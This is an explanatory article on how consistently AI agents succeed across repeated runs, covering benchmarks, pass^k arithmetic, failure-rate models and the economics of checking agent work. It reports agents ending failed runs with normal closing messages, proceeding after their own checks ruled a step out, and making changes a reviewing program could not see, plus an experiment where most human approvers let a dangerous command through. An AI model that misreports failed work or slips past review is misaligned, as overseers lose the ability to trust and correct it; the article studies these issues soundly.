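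Agents with similar average success can differ in consistency. In the dashboard's airline results, one agent had an average success of about 78%, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 79.5%, but its outcome consistency was only about 0.62, compared with 0.83 for GPT-5.5. A model's consistency can also vary between benchmarks, as GPT-5.5 was one of the least consistent agents on GAIA.

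## What do repeated-run benchmarks show for successive models?

In the Princeton study's airline results, repeated success kept pace with average success from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but those results come from 26 tasks with three runs each. A firmer answer needs more tasks, more runs, and at least two models from the same developer tested with the same scaffold.

Several newer benchmarks follow τ-bench's design. In τ²-bench, the simulated customer can take actions as well as talk to the agent. Thinkingbox-Bench, where the customer only talks, is the most useful of these benchmarks for comparing generations of models, because researchers ran every task 20 times with each of 18 models, including older and newer models from four developers.

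### Thinkingbox-Bench

Researchers at Microsoft and four universities wrote the 507 tasks for five invented companies: an online shop, a hotel-booking business, a car insurer, a bank and a consulting firm. In one of the bank's tasks, a newly promoted employee asks for write access to an admin panel that he can only read. Under the bank's policy, the agent must check his current access and, if he needs a different level, treat this as a new access request. In one failed run, the agent tried to grant the access directly, got an error because the employee already had access, and never recovered.

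Scoring works as in τ-bench, so a run fails if the agent makes an extra change to the databases, such as a duplicate support ticket, or leaves out a required one. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's last message, for example to make sure it doesn't reveal confidential information about a hotel.

Most failures would be hard for a company to notice. *One Success Isn't Reliability* examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 of the models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed some data, received no error from its last tool call, and ended with a normal closing message. A company that doesn't know which runs failed can't rerun them, so it needs an agent that succeeds every time.

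The table shows the results for the four developers. "Mixed results" means the agent passed the task in some but not all of its 20 runs.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| o3-pro | 19.3% | 4 | 308 | 195 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 44 | 386 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
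| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 215 | 222 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| **Moonshot AI** | | | | |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 16 | 411 | 80 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| **Alibaba** | | | | |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.9% | 12 | 386 | 109 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

The pass^20 scores below are the share of the 507 tasks that a model passed in all 20 runs. For most of these models, they are a few points lower than the published scores, which use the plug-in formula. Claude Opus 5 seems to be an exception, since its published score of 47.53% matches 241 out of 507.

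### OpenAI's models

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, average success rose by 12 points, from 46.3% to 58.3%, while pass^20 rose by 37 points, from 8.7% to 45.6%. With the plug-in formula, pass^20 rose by 35 points, from 11.8% to 46.9%. By either estimate, repeated success rose by about three times as many points as average success, so it did not lag behind.

Astra's higher average can't explain this. If all tasks were equally hard, pass^20 would be practically zero at an average of either 46% or 58%. Astra also passed 231 tasks every time, far more than other models with about the same average. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 59.2% and passed 102 tasks every time, and Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4% and passed 68.

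OpenAI's progress was uneven. From o3-pro, a 2025 model, to GPT-5.2, average success rose by 27 points and pass^20 by only 8. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, average success rose by 19 points and pass^20 by 17. GPT-5.6 Sol then did worse than GPT-5.4 on both measures, but it may not be a true successor, since OpenAI now sells the Sol line at a fifth of Astra's price.

Astra's average score is seven points lower than GPT-5.4's. If a company sent each model 1,000 requests like those in the benchmark, Astra would get 417 wrong and GPT-5.4 would get 346 wrong. Astra becomes the better choice once the company knows which kinds of request each model can handle. If the company required a perfect record over 20 runs, it could then give Astra 46% of the kinds of request, but GPT-5.4 only 25%.

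Astra's failures are more consistent too. It never passed 147 tasks, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 passed at least 102 of those 147 at least once. Most of the 147 must be solvable, because Kimi-K3 never passed just 31 tasks and so passed at least 116 of them at least once.

One possible explanation is that Astra settles on a single reading of a policy. Each task accepts only one final state, so if a rule is open to two readings, an erratic agent will sometimes choose the accepted one by luck, while a consistent agent will pass all 20 runs or none. The test settings may also have hurt Astra's results. The researchers used medium reasoning effort and limited each response to 4,096 tokens, which could cut off a model that needs to think longer. They tested neither explanation.

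Consistent failure is at least easy to discover, because a single test run reveals it. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time has a 73% chance of passing three test runs in a row, and in that case the company will only find out about the problem later.

### Other developers' models

From Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, average success and pass^20 each rose by 34 points. But the score for Opus 4.6 looks doubtful, because Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model of the same generation, had an average almost twice as high. A chart of failure rates by company in *One Success Isn't Reliability* also implies that Opus 4.6 averaged 38%, not the 32% in the main results. If 38% is right, the average rose by about 29 points, and pass^20 may have risen slightly more.

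Comparing Opus 5 with GPT-5.4 is safer. Their averages are only a point apart, well within the margin of error, but Opus 5 passed 241 tasks every time, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had more tasks that it passed at least once. Opus 5 and Astra therefore have the same profile. They always pass a large set of tasks, always fail a fairly large set, and have mixed results on relatively few.

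The newer Kimi and Qwen models don't have this profile. From Kimi-K2.6 to K3, average success rose by 20 percentage points and pass^20 by 10. From Qwen3.6-27B to Qwen3.8-27B, the gains were 19 and 5 points. Pass^20 gained fewer points than average success in both cases, but it grew much faster in relative terms, and more than quadrupled for Kimi. We would expect a smaller gain in points at these averages because of how pass^k is calculated.

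The number of tasks with mixed results barely changed for Kimi, from 411 to 408, and rose for Qwen, from 386 to 415. The new models passed some tasks that the old ones never passed, and they became reliable on some that the old ones passed only sometimes. But about as many tasks began to give mixed results as stopped giving them. A company that upgraded from Kimi-K2.6 to K3 would have a more capable agent, but the result would be uncertain on about as many tasks as before.

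Kimi-K3's technical report came out in July 2026, less than two months before OpenAI began to release Astra. The strong models of mid-2026 therefore don't all share the high consistency of Astra and Opus 5. Kimi-K3 passed 94% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model tested, compared with 71% for Astra. Kimi-K3 may be the better choice when a correct result is easy to recognise.

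### Errors by the simulated customer

Some of the inconsistency on Thinkingbox-Bench may come from GPT-5.4-mini, which played the customer in every run. It was instructed never to invent facts. To check whether it obeyed, the researchers used two other language models to review 1,000 conversations for each of 15 agents, looking for customer messages that contradicted the earlier conversation or made an unsupported claim that could affect the outcome.

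The checkers flagged 24% of the customer's messages to GPT-5.2, 10% of those to GPT-5.4 and 2% of those to Claude Opus 5. The same model played the customer each time, so the difference presumably came from the agents' behaviour. For example, an agent that asks for details the customer doesn't have gives the customer more opportunities to make something up.

These rates are probably too high, because two human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of flagged messages. But even half as many errors could seriously lower pass^20. The checkers flagged about 300 messages in GPT-5.2's 1,000 conversations. If half the flags are correct and each is in a different conversation, the customer made an error in 15% of runs. If each error halved the chance of success, even an otherwise perfect agent would have a pass^20 of only 21%.

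GPT-5.2 may therefore be more consistent than its score indicates, which would make the improvement up to Astra smaller than 37 points. But customer errors can't explain most of the difference. GPT-5.2 passed its 386 mixed tasks only about half the time, far less often than an otherwise dependable agent would if the customer went wrong in 15% of conversations. Kimi-K2.6 was also highly inconsistent, even though the checkers flagged only about 1% of the messages it received. The check didn't cover Astra or Kimi-K3, so nobody knows how often the customer misled them.

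### ShellBench

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday personal-assistant tasks, such as arranging a clinic appointment. They based the tasks on more than 10 million real user requests and gave each a realistic workspace, typically with nearly 200 files, some out of date. They ran the models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three runs per task in each combination.

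GPT-6 Astra had the highest average success, at 62.5%. It passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three runs and 48.8% in all three (pass^3), so its results were mixed on about a quarter of tasks. Its pass^3 was 14 points below its average success, a slightly larger gap than the 13 points between its average success and pass^20 on Thinkingbox-Bench.

Inconsistent grading may explain some of this. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Random grading errors, like a simulated customer's errors, lower pass^3 more than they lower the average score.

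The pass criteria are also very strict. In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant that four friends can reach and afford and that suits their diets, then name the files it relied on for the budget and timing. Across all models, 522 of 531 runs chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name the right files. Many users would have been happy with those answers, so inconsistency on this task reflects how agents cite their sources more than which restaurant they choose.

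ShellBench shows why comparisons between model generations have to keep the scaffold the same. Astra averaged 64.7% in the Codex scaffold and 62.4% in OpenClaw, a difference of 2.3 points, but its pass^3 differed by seven points (54.7% and 47.7%). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a higher average in Claude Code than in the Pi scaffold (63.0% and 61.0%) but a lower pass^3 (44.7% and 48.3%). If a developer changes the scaffold along with the model, a change in consistency may come from the scaffold rather than the model.

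Most of the 12 models are from the same generation. The closest to a successive pair are DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash, though the newer Flash is in a lower price range. In the four scaffolds that ran both, average success rose 18 points, from 21.8% to 39.7%, while pass^3 rose 11 points, from 8.1% to 19.4%. This is another case of pass^3 lagging in percentage points when averages are low.

A comparison of all 12 models suggests that such a lag may be temporary. The gap between average success and pass^3 is 10 points for GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, which averages 18.8%. It reaches 21 points for Meta's Muse Wonder Full, which averages 47.4%, and falls to about 14 for Astra. If later models follow the same path as they improve, the gap will widen and then narrow, as expected from the arithmetic of pass^k.

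### DMAIC-Bench

Consistency is of little use if an agent makes the same mistake every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested for one such mistake by giving 13 models 97 tasks in industrial quality control. The tasks require an agent to check at several points whether its next analysis is justified. For example, a gauge that accounts for more than 30% of the variation in the data isn't good enough, so the agent shouldn't use its readings to study the production process.

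The models were right 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. In 272 cases, an agent correctly calculated a result that ruled out the next step, but in 201 of them it still took the wrong route. Telling the agents that they were allowed to stop helped some, but 12 of the 13 were still right less than half the time.

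Peng and colleagues ran every task three times, but these accuracy figures come from the first run, so they don't measure consistency. They do show a weakness that wouldn't appear in the gap between average success and pass^k, because an agent that always ignores a failed check fails consistently.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests consistency on questions that should be easy. It has 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The exam tests single answers, without tools or a scaffold, so it measures models rather than agents.

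The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. On family pass^4, which requires a model to be consistently right across both repeated attempts and a family's variants, they scored 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Visual questions accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with questions about text and symbols.

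Much of this drop is arithmetic, since 97% on single attempts becomes 89% over four if the errors are spread evenly. The family score also doesn't measure how much a model's answers vary between runs, because it can include consistent failures. A model that always answers three variants correctly and always gets the fourth wrong still fails the family. Kelly and colleagues deliberately count this as unreliability, because a user who sees a model solve one problem will expect it to solve a nearly identical one.

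The way the researchers chose the questions would also distort a comparison between generations. In May and June 2026, they tried candidate questions four times each on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept only those that at least one model got wrong at least once. Some of those errors were presumably bad luck. Because the questions were selected using these five models' mistakes, their successors could score higher even if they were no more reliable.

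### Which comparisons are like for like?

The two Qwen models provide the best-controlled comparison. They are the same size, and the researchers ran both on their own machines with the same software, scaffold and customer. Consistency gained fewer percentage points than average success, and the number of tasks with mixed results across runs increased. The Kimi comparison is nearly as well controlled and shows the same pattern.

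GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Astra also shared the same scaffold and settings. Across these models, repeated success first rose about as fast as average success, then much faster. But the same effort setting may not produce the same amount of thinking in each model. Koc and colleagues treat effort levels as comparable only within one model, and the choice of level can affect scores as much as a new model generation does. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 29.8% on ShellBench at its lowest effort and 48.9% at its highest, a gain of 19 points, the same as from one Qwen model to the next.

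The like-for-like results therefore don't support a general rule that consistency lags. Pass^20 rose from the older model to the newer one in all four developers' lines, and in OpenAI's it rose much faster than average success. But the OpenAI finding depends on a single benchmark. ShellBench can't confirm it because it includes Astra but not GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. Its results also suggest that Astra may be less consistent on everyday jobs than on Thinkingbox-Bench's business tasks.

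## Why do agents fail at tasks they can do, and what makes them more consistent?

On 408 of the 507 tasks in Thinkingbox-Bench, Kimi-K3 passed at least once and failed at least once, so its failures can't all come from a lack of ability. Agents remain inconsistent even when researchers remove random sampling, the obvious explanation for differences between runs.

### How a small difference becomes a different result

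A chance difference in one word of a model's output usually doesn't matter, but in the Django example from Bjarnason and colleagues, it changed which files the agent searched. The model reads each tool's result before its next step, so all the later steps build on that result.

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) of Adobe looked for where runs of the same question diverge in a system already in use, which answers questions about product documentation. The system decides what to search for, how many searches to launch at once and when to stop, then writes an answer from the pages it has found. The researchers ran 739 questions ten times each. For every question, they knew one page that contained the answer.

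The system retrieved that page in 61.5% of runs. It found the page in at least one of the ten runs for 69.4% of questions, and in all ten for 50.9%, so retrieval was inconsistent on 18.5% of questions. These figures don't measure how often the answers were right, because the system could find the page and misread it, or answer correctly from a different page.

Gupta and colleagues then compared the ten answers to each question in pairs. A language model judged that the two answers differed in 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of the total. In 43.9% of these, the runs first diverged in their searches, and in 20.1% the first difference was how many searches the system launched at the start. When a user asked about usage reporting in one product, for instance, one run began with four searches and another with three. In 18% of the differing pairs, the runs were alike until the system wrote its answer.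 In 185 of these pairs, the answers contradicted each other on the facts.

The results probably exaggerate the importance of searching. Searches come early, so any later difference is also attributed to them. The researchers also left out pairs with equivalent answers, where the number of searches may have varied just as often. A better test would be to fix the number of searches and see whether the answers became more alike, which Gupta and colleagues suggest but did not try. They tested a simpler system that searches only once, and it found the right page just as often (61.8%). But its answers were less complete, scoring 74% compared with 97%, so a fixed search plan might also make answers less complete.

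### Removing the randomness

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* describes experiments that reran the same OSWorld tasks, changing one setting at a time. OSWorld is a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. An agent based on GPT-5 passed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but passed only about 36% in all ten.

In one experiment, researchers ran three smaller, freely downloadable models at temperature 0 with software that prevents rounding errors from varying with how the server groups its calculations. With this setup, a model should always give the same response to the same input. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

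None of the three became consistent. The gap between average success and pass^3 shrank only from about 10 points to 8 for OpenCUA and UI-TARS, and it grew from 11 to 13 for Qwen. With the model's randomness gone, the remaining differences between runs presumably came from the computer. For example, if a web page loads a moment later in one run, the agent gets a different screenshot and may take a different action.

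A second experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the screen, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell by less, which could be due to chance, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore does little to make agents consistent in a changing environment, because they rarely get exactly the same input twice.

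The researchers also had each of the smaller models write a plan before its first attempt and follow that plan in every run. Compared with ordinary sampling, this barely changed Qwen's pass^3 and raised UI-TARS's by less than two points. OpenCUA gained about six points, but the temperature setting had already produced nearly all of that gain. A fixed plan makes runs more alike, but if the plan is poor, the runs will consistently fail.

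### How errors add up over long tasks

The more steps a task has, the more chances there are for something to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability q and can't correct its mistakes. Its chance of completing n steps is q^n, which falls to 50% at

n = ln(0.5) / ln(q)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can do. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of 138 steps, and at 99.9%, on one of 693. A benchmark that tested single steps would show hardly any difference between these agents.

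To test how well models carry out a long series of steps, Sinha and colleagues chose a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns to fall that far.

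Accuracy must therefore have fallen during the run. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. Even with an error-free history, the models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse they did, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so earlier errors make further errors more likely. This can turn one unlucky mistake into a failed run. Larger models lasted more turns but were no less affected by earlier errors.

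Reasoning models did not have this problem. They could also do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 did over 2,100 and Claude Sonnet 4 did 432. Self-conditioning is therefore probably a smaller cause of inconsistency in today's agents, since most of them use reasoning models. But an agent's mistakes also have effects outside the model. A wrong edit to a file, for example, remains until the agent corrects it. Agents have become better at correcting their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while older ones often repeated the failed action.

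Agents find it harder to recover from a bad idea than from a bad edit. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave a GPT-5 agent five machine-learning research problems, with three runs per problem and up to 24 hours per run. The agent had to invent and test a method that beat existing ones, and it succeeded in only one of the 15 runs. In that run, it also beat the solution from a paper that a leading conference had highlighted. Its recurring faults included overconfidence in weak ideas, impatience and poor use of time. On average, it stopped making progress after about nine hours. GPT-5 is now an old model, but the experiment shows how an early choice can determine the result of a long run.

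### A constant failure rate

Toby Ord of Oxford University applied similar reasoning to METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its success rate then halves with each further 50% horizon. For a task of length t and an agent with a 50% horizon of h,

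p = 0.5^(t/h)

If agents failed at a constant rate during a task, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would pass 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 hours, or about 19 minutes. The 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every agent. This model also explains why the two horizons grow at similar rates, since halving the failure rate doubles both.

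When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Its ratio of 4 was close enough to the 3.1 expected from a constant failure rate, given the noise. Later models have ratios of 5 to 10, which are harder to reconcile with a constant rate. METR's method accounts for some of the excess, but a ratio of about 5 remains. A constant rate fits people even less well. METR's human testers had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed less than 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed over 20%.

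One explanation for a higher ratio is that the failure rate falls as the agent gets further into a task, perhaps because the riskiest decisions come early. The Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model how long machine parts last, can describe this with one extra number, the shape κ:

p = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

A shape parameter (κ) of 1 gives Ord's constant failure rate, and a κ below 1 gives a rate that falls as the task goes on. The horizon ratio becomes 3.1^(1/κ), so a ratio of 5.2 requires a κ of about 0.69. An agent's failure rate an hour into a task would then be half its rate after six minutes.

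In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate during a task. Another researcher had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, which means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Most models were around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. The parameter had changed little from older models to newer ones. Newer models had improved because they failed at a lower rate throughout the task, which lengthens the 50% and 80% horizons in the same proportion.

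### Falling failure rates or uneven tasks?

The other explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a possibility Ord had already raised in a footnote. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half the tasks are easy, with a 50% horizon of ten hours, and half are hard, with a 50% horizon of 24 minutes. The whole set then has a 50% horizon of about 83 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes, a ratio of 5. The failure rate appears to fall because most successes on longer tasks come from the easy half.

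We can't determine which explanation is right from the success rate at each task length. We can't even tell which curve to use, as shown by the predictions below for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours. In these predictions, the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve both have a horizon ratio of 5.2.

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Weibull, shape 0.69 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
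| 12 minutes | 93% | 87% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 65% | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 17% | 24% |

The Weibull and logistic curves are almost identical for tasks of up to two hours. They differ on longer tasks, but seeing the difference for the strongest agents would require tasks longer than almost any in METR's suite. In METR's test on held-back results, the two curves did about equally well.

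The logistic curve doesn't require failures to build up over time. The forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating human time as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating. An agent rated h would then complete a task rated t with probability h/(h + t), which is METR's curve with a slope of 1 and a horizon ratio of 4. On this view, an agent may fail an eight-hour task because the task requires a harder idea, not because it offers more opportunities for mistakes.

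Repeated runs provide better evidence. If all 83-minute tasks were equally hard and the agent passed half its runs, two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. In the example with easy and hard tasks, both would succeed 42% of the time, because a task the agent passes once is probably an easy one. METR's repeated runs of a task have the same outcome far more often than chance would predict, which favours differences between tasks as the explanation.

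Zhao (2026) tests this idea in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If the failure rate within each task is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task of the same kind once, since both involve two hours of risk. If the rate falls as the task goes on, the equivalent single task is longer than two hours. For the strongest models in METR's newer data, the typical estimate of this equivalent length was only about 1 hour 26 minutes. Zhao found no model for which the data clearly indicated a falling rate.

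Zhao also cites a similar finding by Merlet Echavarría (2026). The task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row was an estimated 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Ord's original model, which assumes a constant failure rate, would make it four times shorter, so agents are more consistent on individual tasks than that model implies.

Taken literally, Zhao's estimates mean that the failure rate rises during a task, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. But they could also mean that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time people need. To tell which, METR would have to run the same task at several lengths, which its suite doesn't allow. The estimates are also sensitive to the choice of tasks. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed and timed, the data no longer ruled out a constant failure rate for any of the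 ten strongest models. Runs on the same server might also share faults, which would make their outcomes match more often and bias the test towards a rising rate. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding for this single-author preprint, so its results should be checked independently.

Differences between tasks still seem the best explanation for most of the high ratio, so an agent's record on a task is a useful guide to its next run on that task.

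### Are more capable models more erratic?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias and variance. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question has high bias, and one that keeps changing its answer has high variance. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Failures look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal when bias dominates, and more like industrial accidents when variance does. The hypothesis behind this work is that more intelligent systems are less coherent, and in an artificial test environment, variance did come to dominate as models grew larger.

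This can be compatible with Sinha and colleagues' finding that larger models could carry out more steps without a mistake. Incoherence measures the share of the error that comes from variance, and that share can grow while the total error shrinks. Suppose we score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and an agent passes a task with probability p. The variance is p(1 − p) and the squared bias is (1 − p)², which add up to 1 − p, so variance makes up a share p of the error. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time therefore has an incoherence of 20%, and one that passes 95% of the time has an incoherence of 95%, even though its results vary much less.

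For a whole benchmark, scored in the same way, the formula is

incoherence = (average success − pass^2) / (1 − average success)

This calculation gives about 20% for GPT-5.2 and 34% for GPT-5.5 on the Princeton GAIA results. The gap between average success and pass^2 was almost the same for both models, but GPT-5.5 had far fewer consistent failures, so a larger share of its failures were erratic. The two findings are therefore compatible, because failures can become both rarer and harder to predict as models improve.

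### Clearer instructions and better plans

Ambiguous instructions also make agents less consistent, for example when a user asks for a chart as an image and the checker accepts only one file format.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* tested how much this matters by rewriting OSWorld's instructions to spell out what the checker would accept. A further experiment kept the clearer instructions and gave the agent a plan based on its own earlier successful and failed runs of the task, then revised the plan once after another set of runs. The last column of the table shows the gap between average success and pass^3, in percentage points.

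| Change and model | Average success | Pass^3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clearer instructions** | | | |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% | 12.2 → 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% | 9.0 → 5.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% | 15.1 → 17.3 |
| **Plan from earlier runs** | | | |
| GPT-5 | 68.1% → 72.5% | 57.6% → 65.1% | 10.5 → 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% → 73.0% | 67.3% → 66.2% | 5.8 → 6.8 |
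| Kimi K2.5 | 55.5% → 56.3% | 38.2% → 42.4% | 17.3 → 13.9 |

Clearer instructions raised pass^3 for all three models, but for GPT-5 and Kimi much of the gain came from higher average success. GPT-5's average rose almost as much as its pass^3, so it became better at the tasks but only slightly more consistent. The researchers could read the checker's code to see exactly what it required, which most users can't do. Users can get a similar benefit by deciding what counts as a correct result before they give the agent a task.

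The plans based on earlier runs did more to improve consistency itself. Kimi's average success rose by less than a point, while its pass^3 rose by four. These plans included what had worked, unlike those the models wrote before their first attempt. The method needs reliable information on which runs succeeded, though. It also didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose pass^3 fell by four points with the first version of the plan and mostly recovered with the second. The researchers suspect that Claude often used code to make changes that didn't appear on the screen, so the program that reviewed its runs missed them and gave incomplete advice.

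Neither method changes the model. A developer could also train a model for consistency by rewarding it only when, say, four runs of the same task all succeed. This reward would favour tasks the model can almost do reliably, because a one-point rise in the success rate increases the chance of four successes most when the rate is already high. None of these experiments tested whether such training works.

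### Changing the scaffold

Developers can also improve an agent by changing its scaffold, and some now leave that work to a language model. The model reads records of the agent's runs, proposes changes to its instructions, tools or code, and tests the results. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such methods, starting from two scaffolds, MiniSWE and Codex. It tested each on 97 banking customer-service tasks and 89 command-line tasks, with eight runs per task and GPT-5.4 always as the agent's model.

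Of the 16 final scaffolds, 11 had higher average success (which Wang and colleagues call "reliability") than the original, and 10 had a higher pass@8. The two measures moved in opposite directions in four cases, but in three of them pass@8 changed by only one task, which could easily be luck. In the fourth, the agent's average success on the command-line tasks rose from 69.9% to 72.6%, while the number of tasks it passed at least once fell by three.

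Two of the scaffolds for the banking tasks show more clearly why average success isn't enough. Both came from MiniSWE, and both raised average success by about five points:

| Scaffold | Average success | Passed at least once in eight runs | Success rate on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MiniSWE | 27.4% | 54.6% | 50% |
| Improved with AHE | 32.9% | 66.0% | 50% |
| Improved with HyperAgents | 32.6% | 57.7% | 57% |

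The AHE scaffold passed 11 more tasks at least once than the original scaffold did, but it was no more consistent on the tasks it could do. The HyperAgents scaffold added only three tasks overall and gained most of its points by succeeding more often on tasks it could do. But it failed every run of ten tasks that the original had passed at least once, so a company upgrading to it would need to check that it could still do the company's own tasks. All 16 final scaffolds lost some tasks this way.

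Wang and colleagues also read the records of tasks where the number of successes had changed a lot. In seven of the 13 cases where it rose, the main difference was that the agent kept better track of its work, for example by preserving files it would need later or doing dependent steps in the right order. These habits stop small mistakes from ruining a run, but they can take extra work. Eight of the 11 scaffolds with higher average success also cost more per run.

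## How reliable must an agent be to work without supervision?

A scaffold that makes an agent more consistent but costs more per run is only worth paying for if the owner needs the extra consistency. That depends largely on the job, especially on how much work it takes to check a result and how much harm a missed failure would do.

### The break-even success rate

Suppose an agent handles refund requests and succeeds with probability p. An employee can check each result at a cost of c. For now, assume that the check catches every failure and that fixing a failure the employee has caught costs nothing. With checks, the company pays c per request. Without them, the agent fails on a share 1 − p of requests and each unnoticed failure costs L, so the average loss is (1 − p)L per request. Leaving out the check pays when this loss is smaller than c, which means

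p > 1 − c/L

If checking a request costs $5 and a failure costs $250, skipping the check breaks even at a 98% success rate. Without the check, failures would cost the company an average of $12.50 per request at a 95% success rate and $2.50 at 99%.

The table shows the break-even success rate for other costs.

| Cost of a check | $25 failure | $250 failure | $5,000 failure | $50,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
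| 50 cents | 98% | 99.8% | 99.99% | 99.999% |
| $5 | 80% | 98% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| $50 | checking never pays | 80% | 99% | 99.9% |

The success rate an agent needs depends only on how much a failure costs relative to a check. A rate of 80% is enough when a failure costs five times as much as a check, and 50% is enough when it costs twice as much. The 50% and 80% horizons therefore suit only jobs where a failure costs at most a few times as much as a check, such as writing a first draft of an internal script. The cheaper the check, the more reliable the agent must be. If an employee can check a refund for 50 cents, the agent has to be right 99.8% of the time before it makes sense to stop checking.

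### What the calculation leaves out

Fixing a failure usually costs something even when someone catches it in time. If the repair costs r, the break-even rate becomes 1 − c/(L − r). A $50 repair lowers the break-even rate in the example from 98% to 97.5%, so repair costs make little difference unless they are nearly as high as the cost of an unnoticed failure.

If a check catches only a share d of failures, the break-even rate is 1 − c/(dL). That share can be very low. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent and had to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the software replaced one command awaiting approval with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command came early in a session and about 5% when it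 came after 50 or more other requests.

Employees with something to lose may be more careful than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was also promoting an automatic alternative to human approval. But if a $5 check caught only 13.6% of failures, the break-even rate in the refund example would fall from 98% to 85%, though the agent would be no safer. At a success rate of 90%, the company would lose $25 per request without the check and $26.60 with it. It would need a better check or a different way of handling refunds.

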